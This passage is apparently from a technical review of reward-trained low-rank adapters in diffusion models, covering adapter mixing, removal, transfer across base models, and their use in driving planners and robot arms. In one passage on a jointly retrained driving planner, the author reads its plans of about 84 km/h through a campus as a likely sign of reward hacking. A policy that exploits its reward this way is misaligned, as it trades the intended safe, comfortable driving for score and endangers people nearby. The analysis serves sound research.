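| New adapters kept orthogonal to earlier ones | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| New adapters penalised for interfering with earlier ones | 0.118 | 0.025 |

The two unconstrained methods lost what they had learned about the items when the domains came last. The two constrained methods kept some of what they learned first but then had trouble learning the items. The domain datasets were much larger than the item datasets, which may explain part of the effect.

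A low score doesn't mean that an objective is gone. In the second row's method, for example, each item has its own adapter, which the domain training doesn't change. Switching off the domain adapters should therefore let the model draw the items again.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) studied what builds up in a language model's weights when developers repeatedly train and merge adapters. They looked for intruder dimensions, the new singular directions that PEFT can weaken after training. They counted a direction as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every singular direction of the base weights was below a chosen threshold. Adapters often created intruders among the ten strongest directions, while full fine-tuning almost never did.

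To test what the intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix:

W_new = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ,

where σ is its strength, u and v are its output and input directions, and λ is the fraction to keep. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, keeping 30% lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting that training had caused. Weakening base directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to the intruders.

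The model kept the new task and recovered older abilities, which is nearly the opposite of removing an objective. If reward adapters behave the same way, weakening their intruder dimensions would reduce side effects and keep most of the reward.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter before starting the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions. Adapters had caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after a single task, but over the sequence, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with adapters, especially at low ranks.

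Later training can also weaken changes that are already part of the weights. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of image generators directly, then trained the models on unrelated pictures. Edits to the appearance of objects and the identity of people generally weakened.

Their results on gender balance in pictures of professions are less convincing. Training on unrelated pictures with LoRA changed the measured share by 0.115 on average, but each share was measured on only 30 images. Two independent batches of that size from a balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average. The changes also did not always move the share back toward the base model's. For teachers, the share was 0.56 in the base model, 0.53 after the edit and 0.24 after adapter training.

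### Objectives passed on through generated data

Generated pictures are cheap and easy to control, so developers often train on them. For their nature and pose domains, Huang and colleagues generated about 80,000 pictures with FLUX and had people select 6,690 that were plausible, attractive and matched their prompts. Although training used no reward function, PixArt-α's human-preference score on nature prompts rose from 0.273 to as much as 0.289.

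This shows that training on selected pictures can raise a preference score, but not that a reward transferred from one model to another. The score could have risen because people selected the pictures for attractiveness, or because the new model learned to draw animals that it had drawn badly before. A clean test would be to generate two datasets from the same prompts, one with a reward adapter on and one with it off, and train a new model on each.

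*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies traits passed down between language models through repeated distillation, in which each model learns from an earlier one's output. The researchers train the trait into a teacher with a rank-16 adapter, then train another adapter at each later step. Deleting the original teacher's adapter file would not change the later models.

If the new model is a frozen base with an adapter, switching off that adapter removes the inherited effects of the reward, along with everything else the adapter learned from the data. If all the model's weights were trained, the developer needs a copy of the model saved before that training to undo those effects. Screening the generated pictures one at a time may not help, because a loss of variety is visible only across many pictures.

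The one-weight example suggests that leaving the aesthetic adapter on while training a later adapter would keep the reward out of the later one. If the data average 0.9 and the aesthetic adapter is on, the model already fits them, so the new adapter has nothing to learn. With the aesthetic adapter off, it would have to learn the whole 0.9. *AnimateDiff*'s domain adapter uses the same principle, but nobody seems to have tested it with a reward.

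### Moving an adapter to an updated base

A new version of the base model creates a similar mismatch. If the base weight changes from 0 to 0.3, adding the old aesthetic adapter gives 1.2 instead of 0.9. The adapter is still easy to switch off, but it may no longer have its intended effect.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, tested this with six adapters for a video generator, which they moved from a 40-step model to a version that needs only four steps. They measured how much of each adapter's effect survived:

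retention = (new base with adapter − new base) / (old base with adapter − old base).

A retention of 1 means the adapter kept its full effect, and 0 means it kept none. When the adapters were attached unchanged, retention averaged −0.46, so their average effect was to move the score in the wrong direction. Individual adapters ranged from −1.27 to 0.34.

DART needs no training. It uses the difference between the two base models to rotate the adapter's directions, splits the result into rank-one parts, measures how each part affects the new model and adjusts that part's strength. DART raised retention to 0.13. Running the unchanged adapters at a scale of 0.75 gave 0.12 with lower video quality, so neither approach preserved much of the original effect.

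Transfer worked better between two image generators. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, moved adapters for particular objects from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from it. Their method, ProLoRA, matches similar layers and projects the adapter onto directions in the new model's weights. On one measure of object similarity, SSD-1B scored 0.352 without an adapter and 0.539 with one trained for it. Copying the old adapter into matching layers gave 0.475, or 66% of the gain from training a new one, and ProLoRA gave 0.501, or 80%. *LoRA-X* (2025) prepares for the move by restricting the adapter to directions that the base model already uses.

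Briefly retraining an existing adapter may still take less compute than training a new one. *ReWorld* (2026) keeps an interactive video model's fast four-step mode in an adapter, reuses that adapter on new versions of the base model, and trains it for another 2,000 to 4,000 steps when needed.

Researchers have tried several other approaches with language models. *RE-Adapt* (2024) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version, trains the base model on new material and adds the difference back. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) tries to train adapters that will keep working after the base model is updated. *ReLoRA* (2026) adjusts existing adapters using the change in the base weights, and warns that reusing an adapter unchanged may miss interactions between the update and the task.

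If the architecture changes, the old adapter's matrices may not fit the new model. *Heirloom* (2026) trains a new language model with fewer layers and different attention projections on the old personalised model's behaviour. The objective carries over through this training, so subtracting the old adapter from the new model can't remove it.

### Safeguards and their costs

The one-weight example also shows what different safeguards would do. The fidelity objective is best at 1.5 in every row.

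| Safeguard | Fidelity update | Both adapters on | Aesthetic adapter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Train each adapter from the untouched base | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Switch the aesthetic adapter off at random, half the time | 1.05 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| Keep the fidelity update orthogonal | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Retrain from the saved base after removal | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |

Training each adapter from the untouched base makes it safe to remove either one, because neither has learned to compensate for the other. However, the adapters have not been trained together, so their combined effect may overshoot. Kim and colleagues' separately trained adapters worked well together, which is encouraging. *AdapterSwap* (2024) shows how separate adapters help with removal in language models. It trains one adapter on each portion of the data, so removing a document means retraining only one adapter,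 which can be up to 80 times more efficient than retraining on everything.

Randomly switching the reward adapter on and off during further training trains the later adapter to work in both conditions. If the later adapter has only one weight, no value fits both, and the result is 0.45 away from the target in each. A real network has many weights, so training may find changes that work in both conditions, but there is little evidence for this. *AdapterFusion* (2020) mentions early signs that a language model can learn to combine adapters while using only a random subset in each batch, but it used random subsets to save computation.

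Orthogonal updates mainly protect the earlier objective. A model with a single weight has no orthogonal direction left, so the later adapter learns nothing. Larger models have more room, but a layer with 1,000 inputs can still hold at most 125 rank-8 adapters that read from mutually orthogonal directions. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that an earlier method of this kind stops working as concepts accumulate, because every new adapter has to avoid all the previous ones. In *SeqLoRA* (2026), Parsa, Simsar and colleagues nevertheless taught Stable Diffusion up to 101 concepts by training both adapter matrices under an orthogonality constraint, with less leakage between concepts than competing methods.

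Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *OrthAlign*, which trains language models on several preferences, that a direction with little effect on an earlier preference can affect it more once later training strengthens that direction. They therefore measure the earlier reward to decide how many directions the later training may use. This helps preserve the earlier objective, but it doesn't make the earlier adapter safe to remove, because the later one was trained with it in place.

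Some adapters may be safe to drop because others already do the same work. *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026) discards such adapters during continual training, but acknowledges that later tasks could depend on features the remaining adapters do not fully capture.

Retraining from the saved base is the most dependable option when an unwanted reward has already influenced later training. It requires the later training data or reward function and another full run. If the adapted model generated the later data, the developer also has to regenerate that data with the reward adapter off, or the retrained model will learn what the reward favored from the pictures.

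## Reward adapters in driving planners and robot policies

Mistakes in mixing or removing reward adapters are more serious in driving planners and robot policies than in image generators, because a car or robot arm acts on whatever its diffusion policy produces, while people can delete a bad picture. The usual scores can also fail to reflect these mistakes.

### When a machine acts on the output

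Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. One adapter makes the planner pass 2 metres to the left of the obstacle, and another makes it pass 2 metres to the right. Both plans are safe, but their average runs into the obstacle. Blending two picture styles usually avoids this problem, because the result is just a third style.

Output mixing can make this mistake at every denoising step. If each adapter always predicts its own side, the averaged prediction is always the middle. The risk is lower if each adapter still gives the other side some probability, because random noise then pushes the half-finished plan to one side and both adapters start to predict that side. Adapters trained with a very small KL weight put nearly all their probability on one plan, so they should be riskier to mix.

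Errors also accumulate as the machine moves. Suppose every replanning adds 1 centimetre of sideways error. If the policy also corrects 5% of the existing error each time, the car is about 18 centimetres off course after 50 replannings. If an adapter instead makes the existing error grow by 5% each time, the car is 2.1 metres off course. After a single replanning from the correct course, the car is 1 centimetre off with either policy.

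An open-loop test would rate these two policies equally because it scores single plans from recorded situations without executing them. A closed-loop test executes each plan in a simulator or on the road, and the next plan starts wherever the last one led.

### Mixing regional adapters in a driving planner

Li and colleagues' planner has 14.5 million frozen parameters. Its shared adapter has rank 4 and 78,368 parameters, and each of its four regional adapters has rank 8 and 156,736 parameters. The regions are two university campuses (Hongo and Nagoya), the suburb of Kashiwa and a test site called Shalun.

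The reward is a weighted sum of ten terms, with separate weights for each region. The default weights include 4 for avoiding collisions, 2 for progress and 0.5 for comfort. The regional adapters therefore differ in both their training scenes and their reward weights, but their rewards use the same ten terms, so mixing them tests combining regions more than combining rewards.

The main metric is lateral offset, the maximum sideways distance between an eight-second plan and the line of the lane where the car starts. This open-loop measure is crude because it penalizes a correct turn at a junction and gives a parked car a perfect score of zero.

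Li and colleagues tested the planner on three new maps. They weighted each region's adapter in proportion to exp(−d/200), where d is the distance in kilometres between the region and the new map. For one map, an open park, this gave weights of 62% for Nagoya, 20% for Hongo and 18% for Kashiwa. They averaged complete weight matrices, so cross terms can't explain the results. The table gives offsets in metres.

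| Adapter | Research campus | Suburb | Open park | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest region's (Nagoya) | 4.5 | 4.8 | 31.9 | 13.74 |
| Distance-weighted mixture | 4.0 | 4.6 | 38.9 | 15.86 |

The mixture did slightly better on two maps, and its average was worse only because of the park. That result came from ten scenes with a standard deviation of 37 m, so the 7 m difference could easily be chance.

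In a test on other scenes, an equal mixture of all four adapters did worse than the best single adapter, Nagoya, with an average offset of 21.8 m compared with 17.9 m. The four adapters averaged 24.2 m when used separately, so the mixture beat the average of its components, as the hypothesis behind rewarded soups predicts. But that hypothesis is most useful when a user wants a trade-off between several scores, and this test had only one.

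Li and colleagues justify their mixture as an approximation to the average plan, which minimises the expected squared error. That criterion is unsafe for driving. In the obstacle example, suppose a human driver is equally likely to choose either side. Picking a side gives a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8. Driving into the obstacle always gives 4, so it counts as the better plan.

An optimiser also chose the mixing weights by maximising the reward on 20 new scenes. It put 70% of the weight on a single adapter, not the Nagoya one, and the offset rose to 22.8 m. The reward and the offset therefore rank plans differently.

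### Retraining all the adapters together

Retraining reduced the offset much more than mixing did. Li and colleagues unfroze all the adapters and followed the reward's gradient for 500 updates, using 20 scenes from the new suburb and 200 from the four original regions. Over eight runs, the average offset was 6.9 m, compared with 12.4 m for the nearest region's adapter.

These figures and the mixture's 15.86 m come from different scenes, so they aren't directly comparable. But Li and colleagues also tested one retrained planner on the 24 scenes used for the mixture. With every scene weighted equally, retraining reduced the offset from 16.0 m to 7.0 m. Seven of these scenes were in the training set, but the improvement was larger on the other 17.

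The 200 old scenes mainly prevented forgetting. Retraining on the new scenes alone gave offsets as low as 4.0 m but raised the total offset across the four original regions by 17 to 38 m, even with a penalty on distance from the starting weights. Including the old scenes limited that increase to 0.9 m.

A low offset doesn't guarantee a useful plan. Li and colleagues tried two other methods. One had an offset of 5.7 m, but its plans moved forward at walking pace. The other had an offset of 3.4 m, but its plans followed nearly the same path in every scene.

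The jointly retrained planner's plans covered 187 m in eight seconds, up from 164 m for the nearest region's adapter, so it did not creep. But the 187 m plans average 84 km/h through a campus, a suburb and a park, and the team's test vehicle has a limit of 40 km/h. The reward may explain these speeds, because progress has a default weight of 2 and a cap of 200 m, and can therefore contribute up to 400 points if the reward counts it in metres. The whole reward typically reaches 300 to 500 after training, so the other nine terms may have had little influence. I would treat these speeds as a likely sign of reward hacking.

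A larger adapter performed worse. Li and colleagues trained one with rank 128 and 2.5 million parameters directly on the test scenes, yet its offset was between 24.1 and 24.4 m on all three maps. They conclude that adapter size was not the bottleneck, and that some plans with large offsets score highly under the reward and a bigger adapter reaches them sooner. The nearly identical offsets suggest that the planner had collapsed to almost the same path everywhere. But this adapter also trained for four times as many updates and without the old scenes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

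The jointly retrained adapters have not been tested in a closed loop. In a related experiment on nuPlan, a public driving benchmark, Li and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on three cities and tested it on a fourth. With Singapore as the fourth city, the open-loop offset improved from 8.6 to 5.6 m, but the closed-loop score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the share of runs that stayed on the drivable area fell from 97% to 76%. Closed-loop scores fell in all four cities. This adapter learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't test the reward, but it shows that closed-loop driving can get much worse even when the open-loop offset improves.

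### Rolling back one region

Li and colleagues did not test their claim that each region can be rolled back independently. The claim follows from the design as long as the shared adapter stays fixed, because the planner never runs two regional adapters at once.

They repaired the shared adapter by training only that adapter for 500 updates, on versions of the original scenes with rotated lanes, bent centrelines and missing lane edges. They left the regional adapters unchanged. The table shows what can happen when the shared adapter changes, giving the offset in metres with and without the Nagoya adapter.

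| Map | Original shared adapter alone | Original with Nagoya | Repaired shared adapter alone | Repaired with Nagoya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research campus | 14.3 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Suburb | 7.7 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Open park | 46.3 | 31.9 | 21.4 | 12.2 |

The repair made the shared adapter better on every map, but it reversed the Nagoya adapter's effect on two of them. On the research campus, adding the Nagoya adapter lowered the offset by 9.8 m before the repair, but adding the same file afterward raised it by 5.0 m. The best regional adapter also changed from Nagoya to Kashiwa, which averaged 8.9 m over the three maps with the repaired shared adapter. This is direct evidence that one reward adapter's effect can depend on another running beside it.

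Joint retraining makes it even harder to roll back one regional adapter independently, because it changes the shared and regional adapters together. Restoring an old Kashiwa file afterwards would pair it with a shared adapter it was not trained with. The new suburb has no separate file. Its scenes ran with only the shared adapter switched on, so whatever the planner learned from them went into the adapter that every region uses.

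Restoring every adapter file saved before joint retraining is the dependable way to undo it, but this also undoes the changes for every other region. The developer needs an exact list of those files. Li and colleagues list 862,048 trainable parameters for joint retraining, which exceeds the total for the shared adapter and four regional adapters by exactly the size of one rank-8 adapter. They mention a fifth regional adapter elsewhere, so the retraining may have changed that one too.

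If a new regional adapter were trained with everything else frozen, it could be rolled back without affecting the others. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on the bare planner to imitate the distance-weighted mixture. This adapter could not cause forgetting in the other regions, but its average offset was 25.3 m. The mixture it imitated was also poor, so a separate adapter trained on the reward might do better.

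### Switching the reward off

Li and colleagues also compared the base planner with and without the reward adapter for Kashiwa. They counted a plan as uncomfortable if it exceeded a limit on jerk, sideways acceleration or change of speed. For the collision tests, they inserted a simulated car into each scene and checked whether the plan would hit it.

| Planner | Uncomfortable plans | Collisions when a car cuts in | Collisions when the car ahead brakes |
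|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner, no adapter | 0.8% | 17.0% | 48.0% |
| Reward adapter | 81.4% | 39.8% | 67.0% |
| Reward adapter with one layer switched off | 7.4% | 27.4% | 59.1% |
| Average of 12 reward adapters | 88.0% | – | – |
| Preference adapter with imitation | 0.0% | 18.5% | 53.5% |

The reward adapter made the planner worse on comfort and collisions, although its reward has terms for both. None of the 400 sampled Kashiwa scenes contained another road user, so the collision term probably provided little training signal there. Switching the adapter off restores the figures in the first row.

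Averaging 12 reward adapters did not remove the discomfort. Averaging can cancel random differences between training runs, but it cannot remove a flaw that all the runs share.

The third row comes from switching the adapter off in only one layer, the first to receive the noisy plan. Li and colleagues had tried each of the 16 adapted layers in turn, and no other layer changed the share of uncomfortable plans by more than 7 percentage points. They don't report how much of the reward remained after switching off that one layer, so the planner might have become smoother because most of the reward's influence had gone, not because the removal was selective. The collision rates lie between those of the base planner and the full adapter, so the remaining layers still had some effect.

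For the last row, the team trained the same type of adapter on pairs of plans, with a recorded human drive as the good example and a reward adapter's plan as the bad one. Direct imitation of the human drive made up half of the training loss. Without it, the average planned speed rose to 167 km/h. The low-rank form therefore did not cause the discomfort, and imitation seems to serve the same purpose as a KL penalty in image generators.

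The team also drove a real vehicle with a reward-trained shared adapter and the Kashiwa adapter. The vehicle completed the course once, with comfort violations in 47.7% of the recorded frames, compared with 37.7% for a human driver. On a second run it crept forward for 72 m and stopped. The failed run had no comfort violations, so the comfort score was misleading, as lateral offset can be.

*Learning to Explain While Planning* gives closed-loop evidence that rewards and imitation can work together. It adds penalties for breaking six kinds of driving rule, such as speeding or leaving the lane, to the usual imitation loss. The paper compares the adapted planner with the frozen one it started from. This is equivalent to switching the adapter off, which the paper doesn't test separately. The scores below are for difficult nuPlan scenarios in which other cars react.

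| Planner | Overall score | Collision score | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 68.9 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Adapter trained without rules | 69.2 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| Adapter trained with rules | 70.6 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Base planner with collision guidance | 59.9 | 76.7 | 96.0 |

Switching off the rule-trained adapter would lower the collision score by 5.1 points, but 1.4 of those points come from the extra imitation training, so the second row is the right comparison for removing only the rules. On a broader set of scenarios, the adapter again reduced collisions, but the planner made less progress and its overall score fell from 82.7 to 81.4. Switching the adapter off there would improve the overall score but cause more collisions.

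Guidance did much worse in this test. It used only the collision rule, though, and more than doubled the planning time.

### Paired adapters for good and bad plans

Another way to adjust a reward's strength after training is to store it in two adapters with opposite aims. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, call their method DIPOLE. It converts each plan's reward r into a grade between 0 and 1,

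g = 1 / (1 + exp(−r/β)),

where β plays the part of the KL weight. The positive adapter trains on the ordinary denoising loss with each plan weighted by g, so it learns mostly from good plans. The negative adapter uses the weight 1 − g and learns mostly from bad ones. (DiffusionNFT uses a similar pair of weights, but trains one model with both.)

At each denoising step, the planner runs once with each adapter and combines the two noise predictions:

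ε = (1 + ω)ε₊ − ωε₋.

The user chooses ω, which sets how strongly the result moves away from bad plans. To see what this aims for, write p for the distribution of plans before the update. Ideal training would give the positive adapter the distribution p · g and the negative one p · (1 − g), apart from constants. The combination is then

p · g^(1+ω) / (1 − g)^ω = p · g · exp(ωr/β),

because g/(1 − g) equals exp(r/β). Suppose two plans are equally common at first, and r/β is 1 for one and −1 for the other. The better plan's share is 73% with ω = 0, 95% with ω = 1 and 99% with ω = 2.

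Using g and 1 − g, which never exceed 1, is more stable than weighting plans directly by exp(r/β), which has no upper limit and can let a few high-scoring plans dominate training.

The formula is exact for finished plans but only approximate when the planner applies it to noisy ones, as with the output-mixing methods for images. The combined prediction can also fall outside the range between the two adapters' predictions. If the positive adapter predicts a position 2 metres left of centre and the negative adapter predicts the centre, ω = 1 gives a position 4 metres left, which may be off the road.

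Removing the reward's effect requires switching off both adapters. Setting ω to 0 switches off only the negative adapter, so the positive one still favours plans with high rewards. Averaging the two adapters' predictions equally doesn't restore the original policy. In the ideal case, it multiplies p by the square root of g(1 − g), which favours plans with rewards near zero.

Liang and colleagues applied the method to a billion-parameter driving model that takes camera images and instructions such as "turn left". They attached both adapters to the part that generates the path. Their benchmark, NAVSIM, combines safety, comfort and progress into a score out of 100.

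| Model | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 82.5 | 88.3 |
| DIPOLE, trained on the training scenarios | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| DPPO, trained on the test scenarios | 83.5 | 89.0 |
| DIPOLE, trained on the test scenarios | 94.2 | 94.8 |

The score of 94.8 shows how well DIPOLE can optimise for scenarios it has already seen, since it trained on its reward in those scenarios, though not on human recordings from them. The 1.4-point gain in the second row better indicates how it would perform on new roads. In the comparison on the test scenarios, DIPOLE gained far more than DPPO, a policy-gradient method.

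Liang and colleagues call these results closed-loop, but other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a more assertive plan would make another driver brake or swerve.

### Averaging skills and datasets in robot arms

Robot researchers have also tested weight interpolation and averaging, but mostly to combine skills or datasets that a policy learned by imitation. This is only indirect evidence about rewards. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, interpolate between a general robot policy and a version fine-tuned on one new task:

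(1 − s) · (general weights) + s · (fine-tuned weights).

This is the adapter scale s applied to an ordinary full-rank update. They call the method RETAIN.

The RETAIN experiments used about 50 demonstrations of a robot arm wiping a whiteboard and 100 of it putting plates in a rack. In tests with new objects, backgrounds and camera positions, other fine-tuning methods succeeded 30% to 50% of the time on average, while RETAIN reached nearly 80% on the whiteboard and over 60% on the plates. RETAIN also did about as well as the general policy on 44 other tasks. Each test had only ten trials and gave partial credit, so small differences mean little.

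Scaling down an image adapter usually loses some reward but restores variety. Here, the scaled-down update did better than the full one even on the new task when conditions differed from the demonstrations. In simulation, though, success fell to almost zero when s was too low. Unlike a partial change in image style, a partly learned movement may fail completely, for example if the arm drops the plate.

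In the simulated tasks, interpolating only the language part of the policy worked about as well as interpolating everything. In new conditions, interpolation helped more when the general policy had trained on more data. This fits the idea that a lower scale helps by restoring useful abilities of the base model.

Yadav and colleagues also taught the arm the two tasks in sequence, starting the whiteboard training from the interpolated plates policy. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes made by the two rounds of training, the final weights are

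general weights + sΔ₁ + sΔ₂.

Subtracting sΔ₁ might also harm the wiping, because the policy was trained on the whiteboard task with the plates skill already in its weights. The experiments tested whether the arm kept both skills, not whether one could be removed.

These results apply only partly to diffusion policies. The policy on the real arm predicts movements one token at a time, like a language model, and only the simulated experiments used a flow-matching policy. Yadav and colleagues also fine-tuned the full weights. Their comparison included a low-rank adapter, but they did not test it at a reduced scale, which would be easy to add.

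Averaging policies for the same task can work too. In *χ₀*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) collected about 20 hours of demonstrations for each of several laundry tasks performed by two-armed robots. Their method, Model Arithmetic, splits the demonstrations for a task at random, trains a separate flow-matching policy on each part and averages the policies' full weights. In tests of hanging shirts on a rack, every version of this average had a higher success rate and throughput than both the best single policy and a policy trained on all the data, although some versions needed more retries.

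Yu and colleagues got better and steadier results when they chose the mixing weights using recordings of robots recovering from mistakes rather than ordinary demonstrations. Such recordings contain the off-course situations that a robot meets in a closed loop. A developer choosing the weights for two reward adapters could do the same, instead of testing only from on-course starting positions.

The paper's headline result is a success rate nearly 250% higher than that of an existing policy. It is for the complete system, which combines averaging with new training signals, recovery data and smoother control, so the gain can't be attributed to averaging alone.

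Li and colleagues' regional mixtures performed worse than the best single adapter, while Yu and colleagues' averages outperformed the best single policy. Yu and colleagues' policies all learned the same task from random parts of one dataset, so they probably differed much less than Li and colleagues' adapters for four regions. Two reward adapters with conflicting aims, such as speed and comfort, could differ even more. Yu and colleagues leave open whether their method can merge policies for different tasks. Removing one policy from their average would remove the influence of some demonstrations but not an objective, because all the policies share one.
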